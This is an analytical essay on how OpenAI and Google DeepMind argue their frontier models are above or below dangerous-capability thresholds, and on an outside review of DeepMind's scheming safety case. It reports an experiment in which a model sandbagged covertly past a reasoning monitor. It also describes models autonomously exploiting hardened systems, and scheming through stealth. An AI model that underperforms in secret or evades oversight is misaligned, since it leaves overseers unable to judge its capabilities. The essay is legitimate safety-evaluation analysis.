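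Astra's results on the High tests were mixed. On the virology questions it scored 56%, well above the cut-off of 31%, and on a set of unpublished laboratory protocols it scored 48% against a cut-off of 36%. It passed a third cut-off only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. On questions about errors in published protocols it got 41%, or 45% with the same adjustment, and the cut-off was 54%. OpenAI's argument for precaution needs only these steps:

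1. OpenAI should treat a model as High unless it has good evidence that the model is below High. (implied)
2. Astra passed the cut-off on three of four tests. (stated)
3. The remaining test is not good enough evidence by itself. (implied)
4. Therefore, OpenAI should treat Astra as High. (stated)

The argument about Astra includes no claim about what a novice could achieve in a laboratory, which was the hardest part of the argument about o3. Its conclusion is about what OpenAI should do while it is uncertain, so it would remain reasonable even if a later trial found that Astra gave novices no useful help. Saturated tests and doubts about elicitation, which would undermine a claim that a model lacks a capability, are good reasons for caution here.

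The same argument would have justified treating o3 as High. o3 reportedly matched or beat experts wherever OpenAI reported a human baseline, while Astra fell short of the expert cut-off on one test. Their scores aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI may have used different tests for the two models. The main change was in the burden of proof. OpenAI kept o3 below High in April 2025 without showing that it belonged there. By September 2026, it was treating Astra as High even though it hadn't shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

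The weaker argument also supports a weaker conclusion, but OpenAI sometimes states a stronger one. In November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and wrote in its overall assessment that both "meet" the High threshold in biology. This wording was firmer than before. Yet results on the High-level biology tests had slipped slightly since GPT-6 Astra, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the assessment.

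### Cybersecurity: what counts as "sufficiently"

OpenAI gave two reasons in 2025 for rating its models below High in cybersecurity. The models were not "able to sufficiently succeed in the professional-level Capture the Flag challenges", and they could not solve realistic network ranges "without being explicitly given solver code". Yet Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long research tasks, had solved 70% of the professional challenges without using the internet. AI Lab Watch pointed out that OpenAI never said what score would indicate danger.

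1. A model at High would succeed sufficiently at professional challenges. (implied)
2. Success on 70% of them is not sufficient. (supplied)
3. OpenAI's models do not succeed sufficiently. (stated)
4. A model at High would also solve realistic ranges without solver code. (implied)
5. OpenAI's models cannot do this. (stated)
6. Therefore, they are below High. (stated)

Failure to handle a realistic network in the ranges doesn't by itself rule out High, because a model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, which doesn't require finding its way through a network. The challenges have to rule out this second route, and the 70% score makes it harder to argue that they do. Since OpenAI didn't define "sufficiently", it could have said the same about a score of 80% or 90%.

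A defender of the rating could argue that a model might solve most of these challenges and still find few vulnerabilities worth exploiting in real software. Someone planted a weakness in each challenge, so a solution exists, whereas a researcher examining real software may search for weeks and find nothing. The 30% that Deep Research failed may also have been the challenges most like real work. This argument is plausible, and it may be what OpenAI's experts thought, but a reader needs evidence from real software to accept it.

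Later ratings suggest that the verdict was at least reasonable when OpenAI made it. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It also rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's main predecessor, High. By September, OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag challenges because it considered them saturated.

### How OpenAI argued that Astra was Critical

OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and only 25 days later said that the model had reached it. The change was this quick partly because one clear success can be enough to show that a model is able to do something, whereas a claim that it can't depends on failures that might have had other causes.

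The automated tests gave OpenAI weaker evidence than their scores suggest. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model receives known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and tries to turn them into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had received and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it discovered and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

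The stronger evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI told Astra to compromise a widely used browser and gave it source code, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the build it had attacked turned out to lack some of the normal protections. OpenAI asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

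These results show that Astra can break into some hardened systems by itself. The threshold requires "many", and two targets are not enough to show that without a further inference. Irregular's tests of Astra for OpenAI turned up serious vulnerabilities in browsers, phones and cloud databases, and Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader could therefore say that OpenAI had not quite established the Critical rating by this route in September. Rating Astra too high would waste OpenAI's time and money, but it wouldn't leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

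On 1 December 2026, AISI published outside evidence for the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it without help in every run they completed, and both did original security research to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised the network. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

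OpenAI's most detailed evidence concerned individual exploits, but a model can also meet the threshold by carrying out a novel attack from start to finish. AISI's result adds evidence on this second route, and AISI concluded that its findings support the Critical rating for both models. That conclusion calls for some caution because a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than they should have had, which might matter for the rating. Nobody was defending the network, so the test was also easier than an attack on a company with an active security team would be. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, but this doesn't matter for a rating of capability.

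### AI self-improvement: the latest verdict below High

OpenAI's most recent verdict below High is on GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers both Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI determined that Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and Sol does not. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra meets the threshold rather than evading the issue.

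Less than eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI had rated the original GPT-6 Astra below High. That verdict is worth reconstructing because the model must have been fairly close to that threshold.

OpenAI used five tests. In the one it discusses most fully, the model looks for 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, the equivalent of 32 bugs, which OpenAI says is below the cut-off for High. The other tests involve writing efficient code for OpenAI's hardware, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing model within five hours, and taking part in machine-learning competitions. OpenAI describes Astra as strong at writing efficient code and better than GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up training.

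1. A model at High has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. (stated)
2. A model with that impact would reach the cut-off on the debugging test. (implied)
3. Astra, tested at close to its full ability, scored below the cut-off. (partly stated)
4. Its strong results elsewhere do not outweigh this. (supplied)
5. Therefore, Astra is below High. (stated)

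OpenAI gives some support for premise 2. It expects debugging to improve earlier than other research skills, because it involves searching through a lot of information but rarely requires building anything new. If that is right, a model that still falls short at debugging probably falls short at the other skills too.

Nobody knows how a mid-career engineer would score. OpenAI chose bugs that its researchers had eventually solved, so the researchers as a group would score 100%. One engineer working on unfamiliar experiments might fix far fewer than 32. If so, OpenAI's cut-off is stricter than the threshold, and Astra could already have been at High.

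The threshold is also worded in terms of the model's impact on OpenAI's researchers, whereas all five tests measure what the model can do by itself on a set task. An assistant that fixes three-quarters of the bugs in minutes might speed up a team more than one that fixes all of them in a week, and a test of accuracy would not show this.

This mismatch is also the basis of OpenAI's best defence. Its researchers use these models every day, so the company can observe their impact directly, through records of how quickly projects finish and how much work people delegate. Outside testers have no comparable data. If OpenAI had found that Astra's effect was smaller than that of a good engineer, that would be better evidence than any of the five tests. But the Astra card's self-improvement section contains no such finding, and OpenAI would have to publish at least a summary before outsiders could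 give it any weight.

The argument about GPT-6.2 Sol has one advantage over the September argument, which is that Sol can be compared with GPT-6.2 Astra, a model OpenAI rated as reaching the threshold. If the tests clearly separate the two models, the cut-offs look less arbitrary. If the models score almost the same, the verdict on Sol depends on small differences in tests that only approximate the threshold.

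A mistake about self-improvement would do less harm than one about biology. OpenAI's guidelines require only stronger security for models that reach High in self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the April 2025 text, describes models below that threshold as not "scary" in this category.

### Arguing "not Critical"

When a model reaches High, OpenAI still has to argue that it isn't Critical. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI based this argument in biology on four tests of biological design. The scores below are the best achieved by either Astra or a version of it trained not to refuse.

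| Test | Best score | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus assemble properly | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which animal cells three bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how a virus and its bacterial host will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

1. Enabling an expert to create a dangerous new threat requires skill in biological design. (implied)
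2. A model with that skill would reach at least one of the cut-offs. (implied)
3. Astra reached none of them. (stated)
4. A model without that skill could not produce a biological threat by itself either. (supplied)
5. Therefore, Astra does not need to be treated as Critical. (stated)

In one respect this argument is better than the one about o3, because the evidence supports the conclusion. A model must do so much to be rated Critical that Astra can still fail at many of the tasks, and one missing skill rules out any route that requires it. Arguing that a model is "below High" has become difficult because models already have most of the knowledge a novice needs. The developer has to show that the user still lacks some practical skill, which usually means running a laboratory trial.

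But premise 4 looks false. A model can also meet the threshold by completing the whole process for a *regulated* threat, and making a known pathogen doesn't require designing anything new. The model would, however, have to run laboratory equipment without people. OpenAI lists laboratory automation among the main obstacles at the Critical level, yet none of the four tests measures it. Perhaps it seemed obvious that Astra couldn't run a laboratory alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test OpenAI did include, of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out, but OpenAI classed it as exploratory.

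The cut-offs for Critical are also less secure than those for High, which mostly come from the measured performance of experts. OpenAI had little to compare with for the Critical tests, so it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says that setting a cut-off "is difficult" for three of the tests. Three of Astra's four scores are far enough from the cut-off that a moderate error wouldn't change the result, but the gap is small on the virus-assembly test. Mowshowitz doubted that the GPT-6.2 models were Critical in biology, but was "not so confident that they don't" deserve the rating.

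Sandbagging threatens both of GPT-6 Astra's remaining verdicts of inability, "not Critical" in biology and "below High" in self-improvement. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. OpenAI then told it to avoid detection as well, and a monitor that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor had flagged nearly all of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on purpose. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

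Astra was following instructions in the experiment, so the result doesn't show that it sandbagged on the real tests. But OpenAI can no longer use clean transcripts to support the premise that the model was trying. Its own framework suggests either using an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or setting a cautious upper bound on the score. Counting refusals as correct provides such a bound for refusals, but doesn't account for deliberately wrong answers.

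In self-improvement, whether a model had reached Critical became a pressing question only when GPT-6.2 Astra reached High. OpenAI can easily argue that the model has not spent several months producing generations of progress in a fifth of the usual time, because the company would have noticed. But that sign can appear only after the acceleration has lasted for months, so a verdict based on it would remain correct until it was too late to be useful. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before then. The critique also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation of progress and that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 card with no outside evaluators.

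The other sign of Critical, a superhuman research scientist, could in principle appear earlier. The threshold does not yet include a test for one, so OpenAI would need to say how it would recognise it. The critique proposes that OpenAI instead halt when an independent body finds that a model's METR time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, has passed two months. That would be more concrete, but time horizons have become harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

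## Google DeepMind's critical capability verdicts

Google DeepMind relies on its tests for more than OpenAI does, because it uses one round of them to reach a verdict on later models as well. Its method depends on the gap between a critical capability level and a lower alert threshold, which is defined as a result on what Google calls "early warning evaluations".

### The rule for models between tests

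Google states in its May 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company can "assume" that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level either.

A village might use its river gauge in the same way. Someone reads the gauge every morning and checks the water against a warning mark one metre below the top of the bank. If the water is below the mark, people can sleep safely that night, because the river has never risen by a metre in a day. But past floods don't show how fast the river would rise if a dam burst upstream.

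Written out, the rule looks like this:

1. The model scored below the alert threshold. (stated)
2. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is large enough for the progress Google expects before the next round of tests. (stated)
3. Progress will not be faster than Google expects. (implied)
4. Google will test again on schedule, or sooner if capabilities jump exceptionally. (stated)
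5. Therefore, no model developed before the next round will reach the critical level. (stated)

Premise 3 is about the pace of progress. The card calls it the "approximate continuity assumption" and cites another Google paper that discusses it, but gives no evidence for it.

The rule is safe only if *r* × *T* + *e* ≤ *C* − *A*, where *r* is the fastest rate at which capability might grow, *T* is the time until the next test, *e* is the amount by which testers underestimate the model, *C* is the critical level, and *A* is the alert threshold. Google says that its alert thresholds are "significantly below" the critical levels, but gives no figure for any of these quantities.

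Premise 4 offers some protection if premise 3 fails, provided Google notices the jump. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google looks for jumps with general tests of coding, reasoning and similar skills. A model that had improved mainly at virology might not stand out on those tests.

Google's releases offer some evidence on the rule. From its tests of Gemini 2.0, Google predicted that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unlikely to reach any critical level. Later tests of 2.5 Pro supported this, although the model passed one alert threshold, for cyberattacks. Google then made the same prediction about its next models in every area except cyberattacks. Within three months it published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which covers a variant that does more reasoning before it answers. Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons, and at first Google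 could not rule out that it had reached the critical level too. After further analysis, Google concluded that it had not. By Google's account the prediction held, but Google needed a new assessment to show that, and it would have missed the warning if it had relied on the rule alone.

### The weapons verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerned models that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The help had to increase substantially the actor's ability to cause mass casualties, compared with using no generative AI. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the alert threshold, and argued as follows:

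1. A model at the critical level gives a low-resourced actor significant assistance. (stated)
2. A model that did so would "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottleneck stages. (implied)
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not. (stated)
4. Therefore, it is below the critical level. (stated)

Premise 2 requires more of a dangerous model than the threshold does. A model that gets someone past a difficult stage half the time has given significant help, and so has one that gets them past three difficult stages out of four. Google accepts that the model potentially lowers barriers at several stages and provides "incremental uplift" over searching public sources, but doesn't explain why this falls short of significant assistance. Elsewhere it writes that the model did not get users through "all" the key steps, which implies an even stricter requirement.

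Google also notes that much of what Gemini 2.5 Pro produced was already available from Gemini 2.0. This is reassuring about the new release but irrelevant to a threshold that compares using the model with having no generative AI.

The only numbers published in support of premise 3 come from six multiple-choice tests on virology, laboratory methods, and knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results only with those of earlier Gemini models, and it scored higher than they did on all six. The Future of Life Institute credited Google with human baselines as well, but the model card describes none. Rising scores with no human comparison can't show that a model lacks something an attacker needs.

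Premise 3 therefore depends on how experts judged the model's answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The questions ranged from ones a novice might ask to ones only someone with a PhD and years of experience could answer. This is a sensible way to test whether a model gets people past a bottleneck. But Google didn't publish the scores, the number of experts or the number of stages at which the model failed. Google may have to keep the bottlenecks themselves secret, but totals would reveal little to an attacker.

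The gap is widest for chemical weapons. Google did not ask any open-ended questions of its own about them, and it omitted the outside testers' chemistry findings from the card. The only published evidence on this part of the threshold is one multiple-choice test.

### The cyber verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The cyber verdict on the same model has better support, even though cyber is the area where the model passed an alert threshold. To reach the critical level called Cyber Uplift Level 1, a model must cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold compared with 2024 tools. Google matched the three difficulty levels of its challenges to a college student, a graduate student and an experienced professional.

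| Challenges solved | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous attacks, March version | 75 of 76 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Range of attack skills, March version | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
| Range of attack skills, May version | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 |

Google argued that the hard challenges represent real attacks and that the model failed most of them. Unlike the weapons scores, low scores like these can support a verdict that the model lacks the capability. Google gave no cut-off, so nobody can tell how many hard challenges would correspond to a tenfold saving.

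A charitable reader can supply part of the missing warrant. A model can't cut the cost of an attack to a tenth if it doesn't help with a stage that accounts for more than a tenth of that cost. A model that fails two-thirds of the professional-level challenges probably fails to help with at least one such stage. This isn't certain, because the share of challenges it fails may not match the share of the cost it leaves in place.

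The argument is weaker for a second critical level, which concerned much cheaper attacks on organisations with limited security. Google again cited the hard challenges, but breaking into a poorly defended organisation may not require professional skill, and the model solved most of the medium challenges in the autonomous set.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, so Google could not use its rule to cover the May 2025 update and repeated some of the cyber tests instead. Google also warned that a revised model might reach the critical level within months, and promised to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

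Google was more cautious about AI research than its tests required. The critical level for uplift was a substantial acceleration of AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Google answered "Likely no", acknowledged that it had no dedicated test, and called its reasoning "an inability argument". It inferred from the model's poor median result on METR's research tasks that the model probably could not speed up any significant part of research. The recalculated average makes that inference less secure.

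### What changed with Gemini 3 Pro

In September 2025 Google DeepMind rewrote its framework to assess how much additional harm to expect in the real world, rather than mainly a model's capability in isolation. Two months later Google found Gemini 3 Pro below every critical level:

| Area | Alert threshold reached? | Google's reason for placing it below the critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No | Accurate answers, but little that was new and too little detail |
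| Cyberattacks | Yes | Solved none of 13 new challenges from start to finish |
| Harmful manipulation | No | More effective than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models |
| AI research | No | Overall score on METR's tasks substantially below the alert threshold |

The weapons entry looks less worrying than the one for Deep Think, which had reached the alert threshold three months before, because Google changed the standard to one it described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on tests of laboratory work and showed no significant change on virology. The new critical level covers actors with low to medium resources, and is reached if help from the model would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how likely they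 are to succeed, as well as on the model. Google calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain, so the verdict now has an uncertain premise about the world as well as one about the model.

The published evidence improved a great deal. Experts divided attack scenarios into stages and compared the model's help at each stage with what someone could find online. Unlike the questions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, these scenarios included chemical weapons. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, apparently the one that Hong and colleagues later published, but the Gemini model tested in it was the older 2.5 Pro.

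Google dropped the wording about "consistently or completely" passing bottlenecks from the verdict and now emphasised novelty. This creates a new weakness, because a model can help an attacker by collecting scattered public information, which Google had counted as uplift in the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The problem is clearest for nuclear weapons, where Google's red-teamers found the answers generally accurate and actionable but hardly new. Outside testers considered the answers on radiological and nuclear weapons not actionable or complete enough for significant uplift. Google called the two sets of findings consistent without explaining the difference.

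Other outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained people in chemistry and biology, but gave others minimal and "sometimes negative" help. Google had just extended the threshold to cover actors with medium resources, who may well employ trained people. The time savings therefore matter more under the new threshold than under the old one, and Google's case depends on its judgement that they would not add severe harm.

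Most of the evidence behind Google's earlier cybersecurity verdict did not hold for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges on attack skills, up from 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had described these challenges as representative of real attacks, so its old argument could no longer support a verdict of inability. Google's new argument relies on a second, harder set of challenges, none of which the model completed. A harder test is a legitimate replacement if attackers need the skills it measures. But a person can finish what a model starts, and Google had written in the earlier card that even partial automation could make sophisticated attacks cheaper. A count of complete solutions is therefore better evidence against full automation than against uplift to human attackers.

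Google worked with subject-matter experts to study more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. It split each attack into seven phases and estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might automate. This analysis, which the verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro had lacked, could connect test results with savings for attackers. But Google also removed the tenfold saving from its definition of the critical level, which now requires "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Although outsiders now have a better account of the method, they can no longer check it against a specific number.

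The manipulation verdict relies on finding no significant gain over earlier models. That finding is reassuring only if those models were safely below the critical capability level for manipulation, and this framework was the first to include that level. Google labels the level exploratory.

The report also says that if Google can't rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level, it designates the model accordingly and applies safeguards as if the model had reached that level. Google therefore has to show that a model is below the level before concluding that it lacks the capability.

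### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google published no new dangerous capability results for its smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the verdict for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash is less capable. This inference is safer than the rule for models between tests because it doesn't depend on the pace of progress. It still requires that a model weaker overall isn't stronger in any dangerous capability.

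Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. It reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google had run additional cyber tests because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, but its explanation was much shorter than before. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, an outside commentary, criticized Google for offering only a quick summary. On AI research and misalignment, Google reported impressive gains without details and judged the model too inconsistent to qualify. That inconsistency is only weakly reassuring when a laboratory can run the model many times and keep the best result.

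In July 2026 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, discussed the biological risks of AI in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). She said the company had not yet reached a critical level and would not launch a model that was reaching one without appropriate safeguards. A launch therefore does not by itself show that the company judged the model to be below a critical level.

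Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October with a far longer report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Unlike the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, the report addresses deliberate underperformance in its weapons chapter. It also applies the new tracked levels to both weapons and loss of control.

Google's argument about AI research now includes two findings about research itself. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", which is much more closely related to a threshold about the speed of progress than a score on METR's tasks was. It also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved, which is evidence against full automation. But both findings describe research with the models available at the time, so Google again has to assume something about the pace of progress to cover later models.

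That assumption is harder to defend now that releases are more frequent. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists four successive Flash models dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026, the last three within about six weeks. An interval between tests that once included one new model may now include several.

A model can score much higher than its predecessor. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, the next model after Argon, scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test on which Argon scored 42.0%. As of 23 November, the company's list of model cards had no entry for Carbon. Argon's results could cover Carbon only if the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is wide enough for a gain of that size, and outsiders don't know how wide it is.

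## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case and its outside review

Anyone who wants to check an inability argument usually has to write it out first, but Google DeepMind has once published its own. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (May 2025), includes a safety case for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the developer intended. The researchers drew their argument as a diagram of claims and evidence, much like the Goemans template, and listed doubts about several of their own steps. Outside reviewers could therefore object to Google DeepMind's actual premises instead of guessing at them.

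### The argument and the tests

The safety case concerns a model that a company uses for its own work. Such a model might sabotage code or research, or mislead the people who rely on its advice. Phuong and colleagues argue that it would need two abilities to do severe harm in this way. One is stealth, the ability to get around oversight without raising suspicion. The other is situational awareness, the ability to work out the details of its own deployment and use them. Put as numbered premises, the argument is:

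1. Ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, unless they are exceptionally good at evading it.
2. AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter here, and companies will oversee them at least as well.
3. Therefore, a scheming model would need stealth at the level of the best humans.
4. It would also need at least basic situational awareness.
5. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
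6. Therefore, it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Because the harm requires both abilities, Google DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one. The argument also allows for a misaligned model, so Google DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the model has good intentions, which would be much harder.

The evidence for premise 5 comes from 16 tests. In five tests of stealth, the model had to reach a goal without arousing suspicion, and the researchers compared its results with those of people. Most of the eleven tests of situational awareness set a task that the model could finish only by noticing and changing something about its own set-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most informative stealth tests and on the awareness tests in general. Google later reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of the eleven awareness tests and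 one of four stealth tests. (Elsewhere in the same report, Google counts five stealth tests and doesn't explain the difference.)

### How the reviewers worked

Stephen Barrett led a team of six who examined the safety case and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified what its main claim meant before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

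The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) after seeing older kinds of safety case struggle with new problems, such as self-driving vehicles and other autonomous systems that use machine learning. Bloomfield also worked on the review. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains the method's three perspectives on an argument. Reviewers check whether each step is sound (positive), search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument (negative), and consider the doubts that remain (residual). Somebody must explicitly accept those remaining doubts before the case is complete.

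A developer therefore has to respond to each defeater, not just list it. Barrett and colleagues had earlier worked through an example from the Goemans template, in which a developer relies on monitoring to detect every novel cyberattack within a day. If someone doubts that it will, the developer can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system to remove the doubt, or accept that some attacks will be detected late and explain why that risk is tolerable.

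Before starting the structured work, each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts. These notes already contained rough versions of many of the later findings, and the reviewers with the most experience of AI and safety engineering had spotted the most. The structure mainly helped them attach each doubt to a particular step. Their final list has twenty defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind's researchers had already noted.

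### What the conclusion covers

Phuong and colleagues never define "severe harm". In a separate paper, Google DeepMind describes severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves society to decide exactly which ones qualify. The reviewers couldn't look for exceptions to a claim about an undefined harm, so they defined severe harm as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands.

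The claim at the top of the diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is also broader than the argument below it, which covers only scheming. A misaligned model might also do harm openly, or by pursuing a badly specified goal without deceiving anyone. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent these harms too. In that case, the conclusion depends on oversight even more than the diagram shows.

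Yet Phuong and colleagues' safety case doesn't describe the oversight, including who would review the model's work, how quickly a reviewer could step in, and who could shut the model down. The scope is also unclear, because "internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Android, Chrome and Search. An assistant that drafts code for one laboratory can do far less damage than an agent with access to software updates for billions of phones.

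It is also unclear whether "the model" includes the software around it. The reviewers' sketch of a realistic deployment has eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors, but the tests examined only the language model. Other components can make up for what the model lacks. Its instructions may state where it is running, and its memory may let it learn more each day. A model could therefore fail a test of situational awareness and still have all the information it needs once deployed.

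Phuong and colleagues expected the argument to cover immediate successors of the tested models within four months, but gave no measurable sign that it had expired sooner. The reviewers thought this especially risky because scheming requires some abilities that customers want and developers are trying to improve, such as planning ahead and understanding the model's surroundings.

### Oversight and the counter-examples

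Premise 1 supports all of the argument's claims about stealth. In the diagram, its evidence is "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper. Instead they found a short paragraph, which they called an "intuitive analogy", asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

Google DeepMind's own researchers had noted reasons to doubt that the analogy carries over to AI. A model can act faster than people can respond, has more opportunities to do harm, and may write code that no reviewer fully understands. Companies also have economic reasons to watch it less closely than they watch their staff. These are serious doubts about premise 2, and Phuong and colleagues neither answered them nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

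Premise 4 has weak support too. Phuong and colleagues cite expert consensus, but one of the two sources they rely on also describes ways for AI to go wrong that require no situational awareness. The other supports the claim that a model needs some situational awareness to scheme deliberately, but doesn't establish how much.

The reviewers then looked for real cases in which people had caused great harm under ordinary oversight. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases staff had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed, so the harm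 didn't require any skill at concealment.

Both were accidents, so they may not bear on a claim about covert sabotage. The CrowdStrike incident does refute the premise as worded in the diagram, "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", because it makes no exception for accidents. But Google DeepMind could limit the premise to people who intend harm, and that narrower premise would be enough for its argument about scheming.

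The accidents are some evidence even against the narrower premise, because harm that gets past checks by accident doesn't take exceptional stealth to cause on purpose. A saboteur at CrowdStrike could have submitted the same update and passed the same checks, with only enough stealth to look careless. Investigators might have caught the saboteur, but only after the computers had crashed.

Still, companies release a huge number of updates, and very few cause disasters. A saboteur would have to know which flaw the checks would miss, and might have to hide the work of finding it. Two accidents can't show how much stealth that would take. Both accidents also depended on access to a system that could do immense damage at once. Phuong and colleagues don't specify what access Gemini would have, so readers can't tell how close the comparison is.

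Another problem with the Knight Capital example is that the loss was less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers had chosen as their own minimum for severe harm. They mention a better example only in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised bets that one of its traders had concealed with fictitious trades. He wanted to make money, not to harm the bank, but the concealment was deliberate and the loss was well above the reviewers' minimum. The reviewers don't regard this as "top-human" stealth, but neither they nor Google DeepMind define that level, so a defender of the premise could reply that the trader had reached it.

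The counter-examples therefore show that premise 1 needs real evidence, such as a study of past sabotage by insiders, rather than a short analogy. They don't show that a scheming model could succeed without exceptional stealth.

### How strongly the tests support the claims

To judge the test results, the reviewers used confirmation theory. It compares how likely a piece of evidence *E* would be if a claim *C* were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

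*P*(*E* given *C*) ÷ *P*(*E* given not-*C*)

A ratio well above 1 means the evidence strongly favours the claim, and a ratio near 1 means the evidence hardly matters. The reviewers used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of publishing numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and many of the tests overlap.

| Claim | How well the evidence confirms it |
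|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderately |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on them | Moderately |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weakly |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weakly |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails them | Moderately |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weakly |

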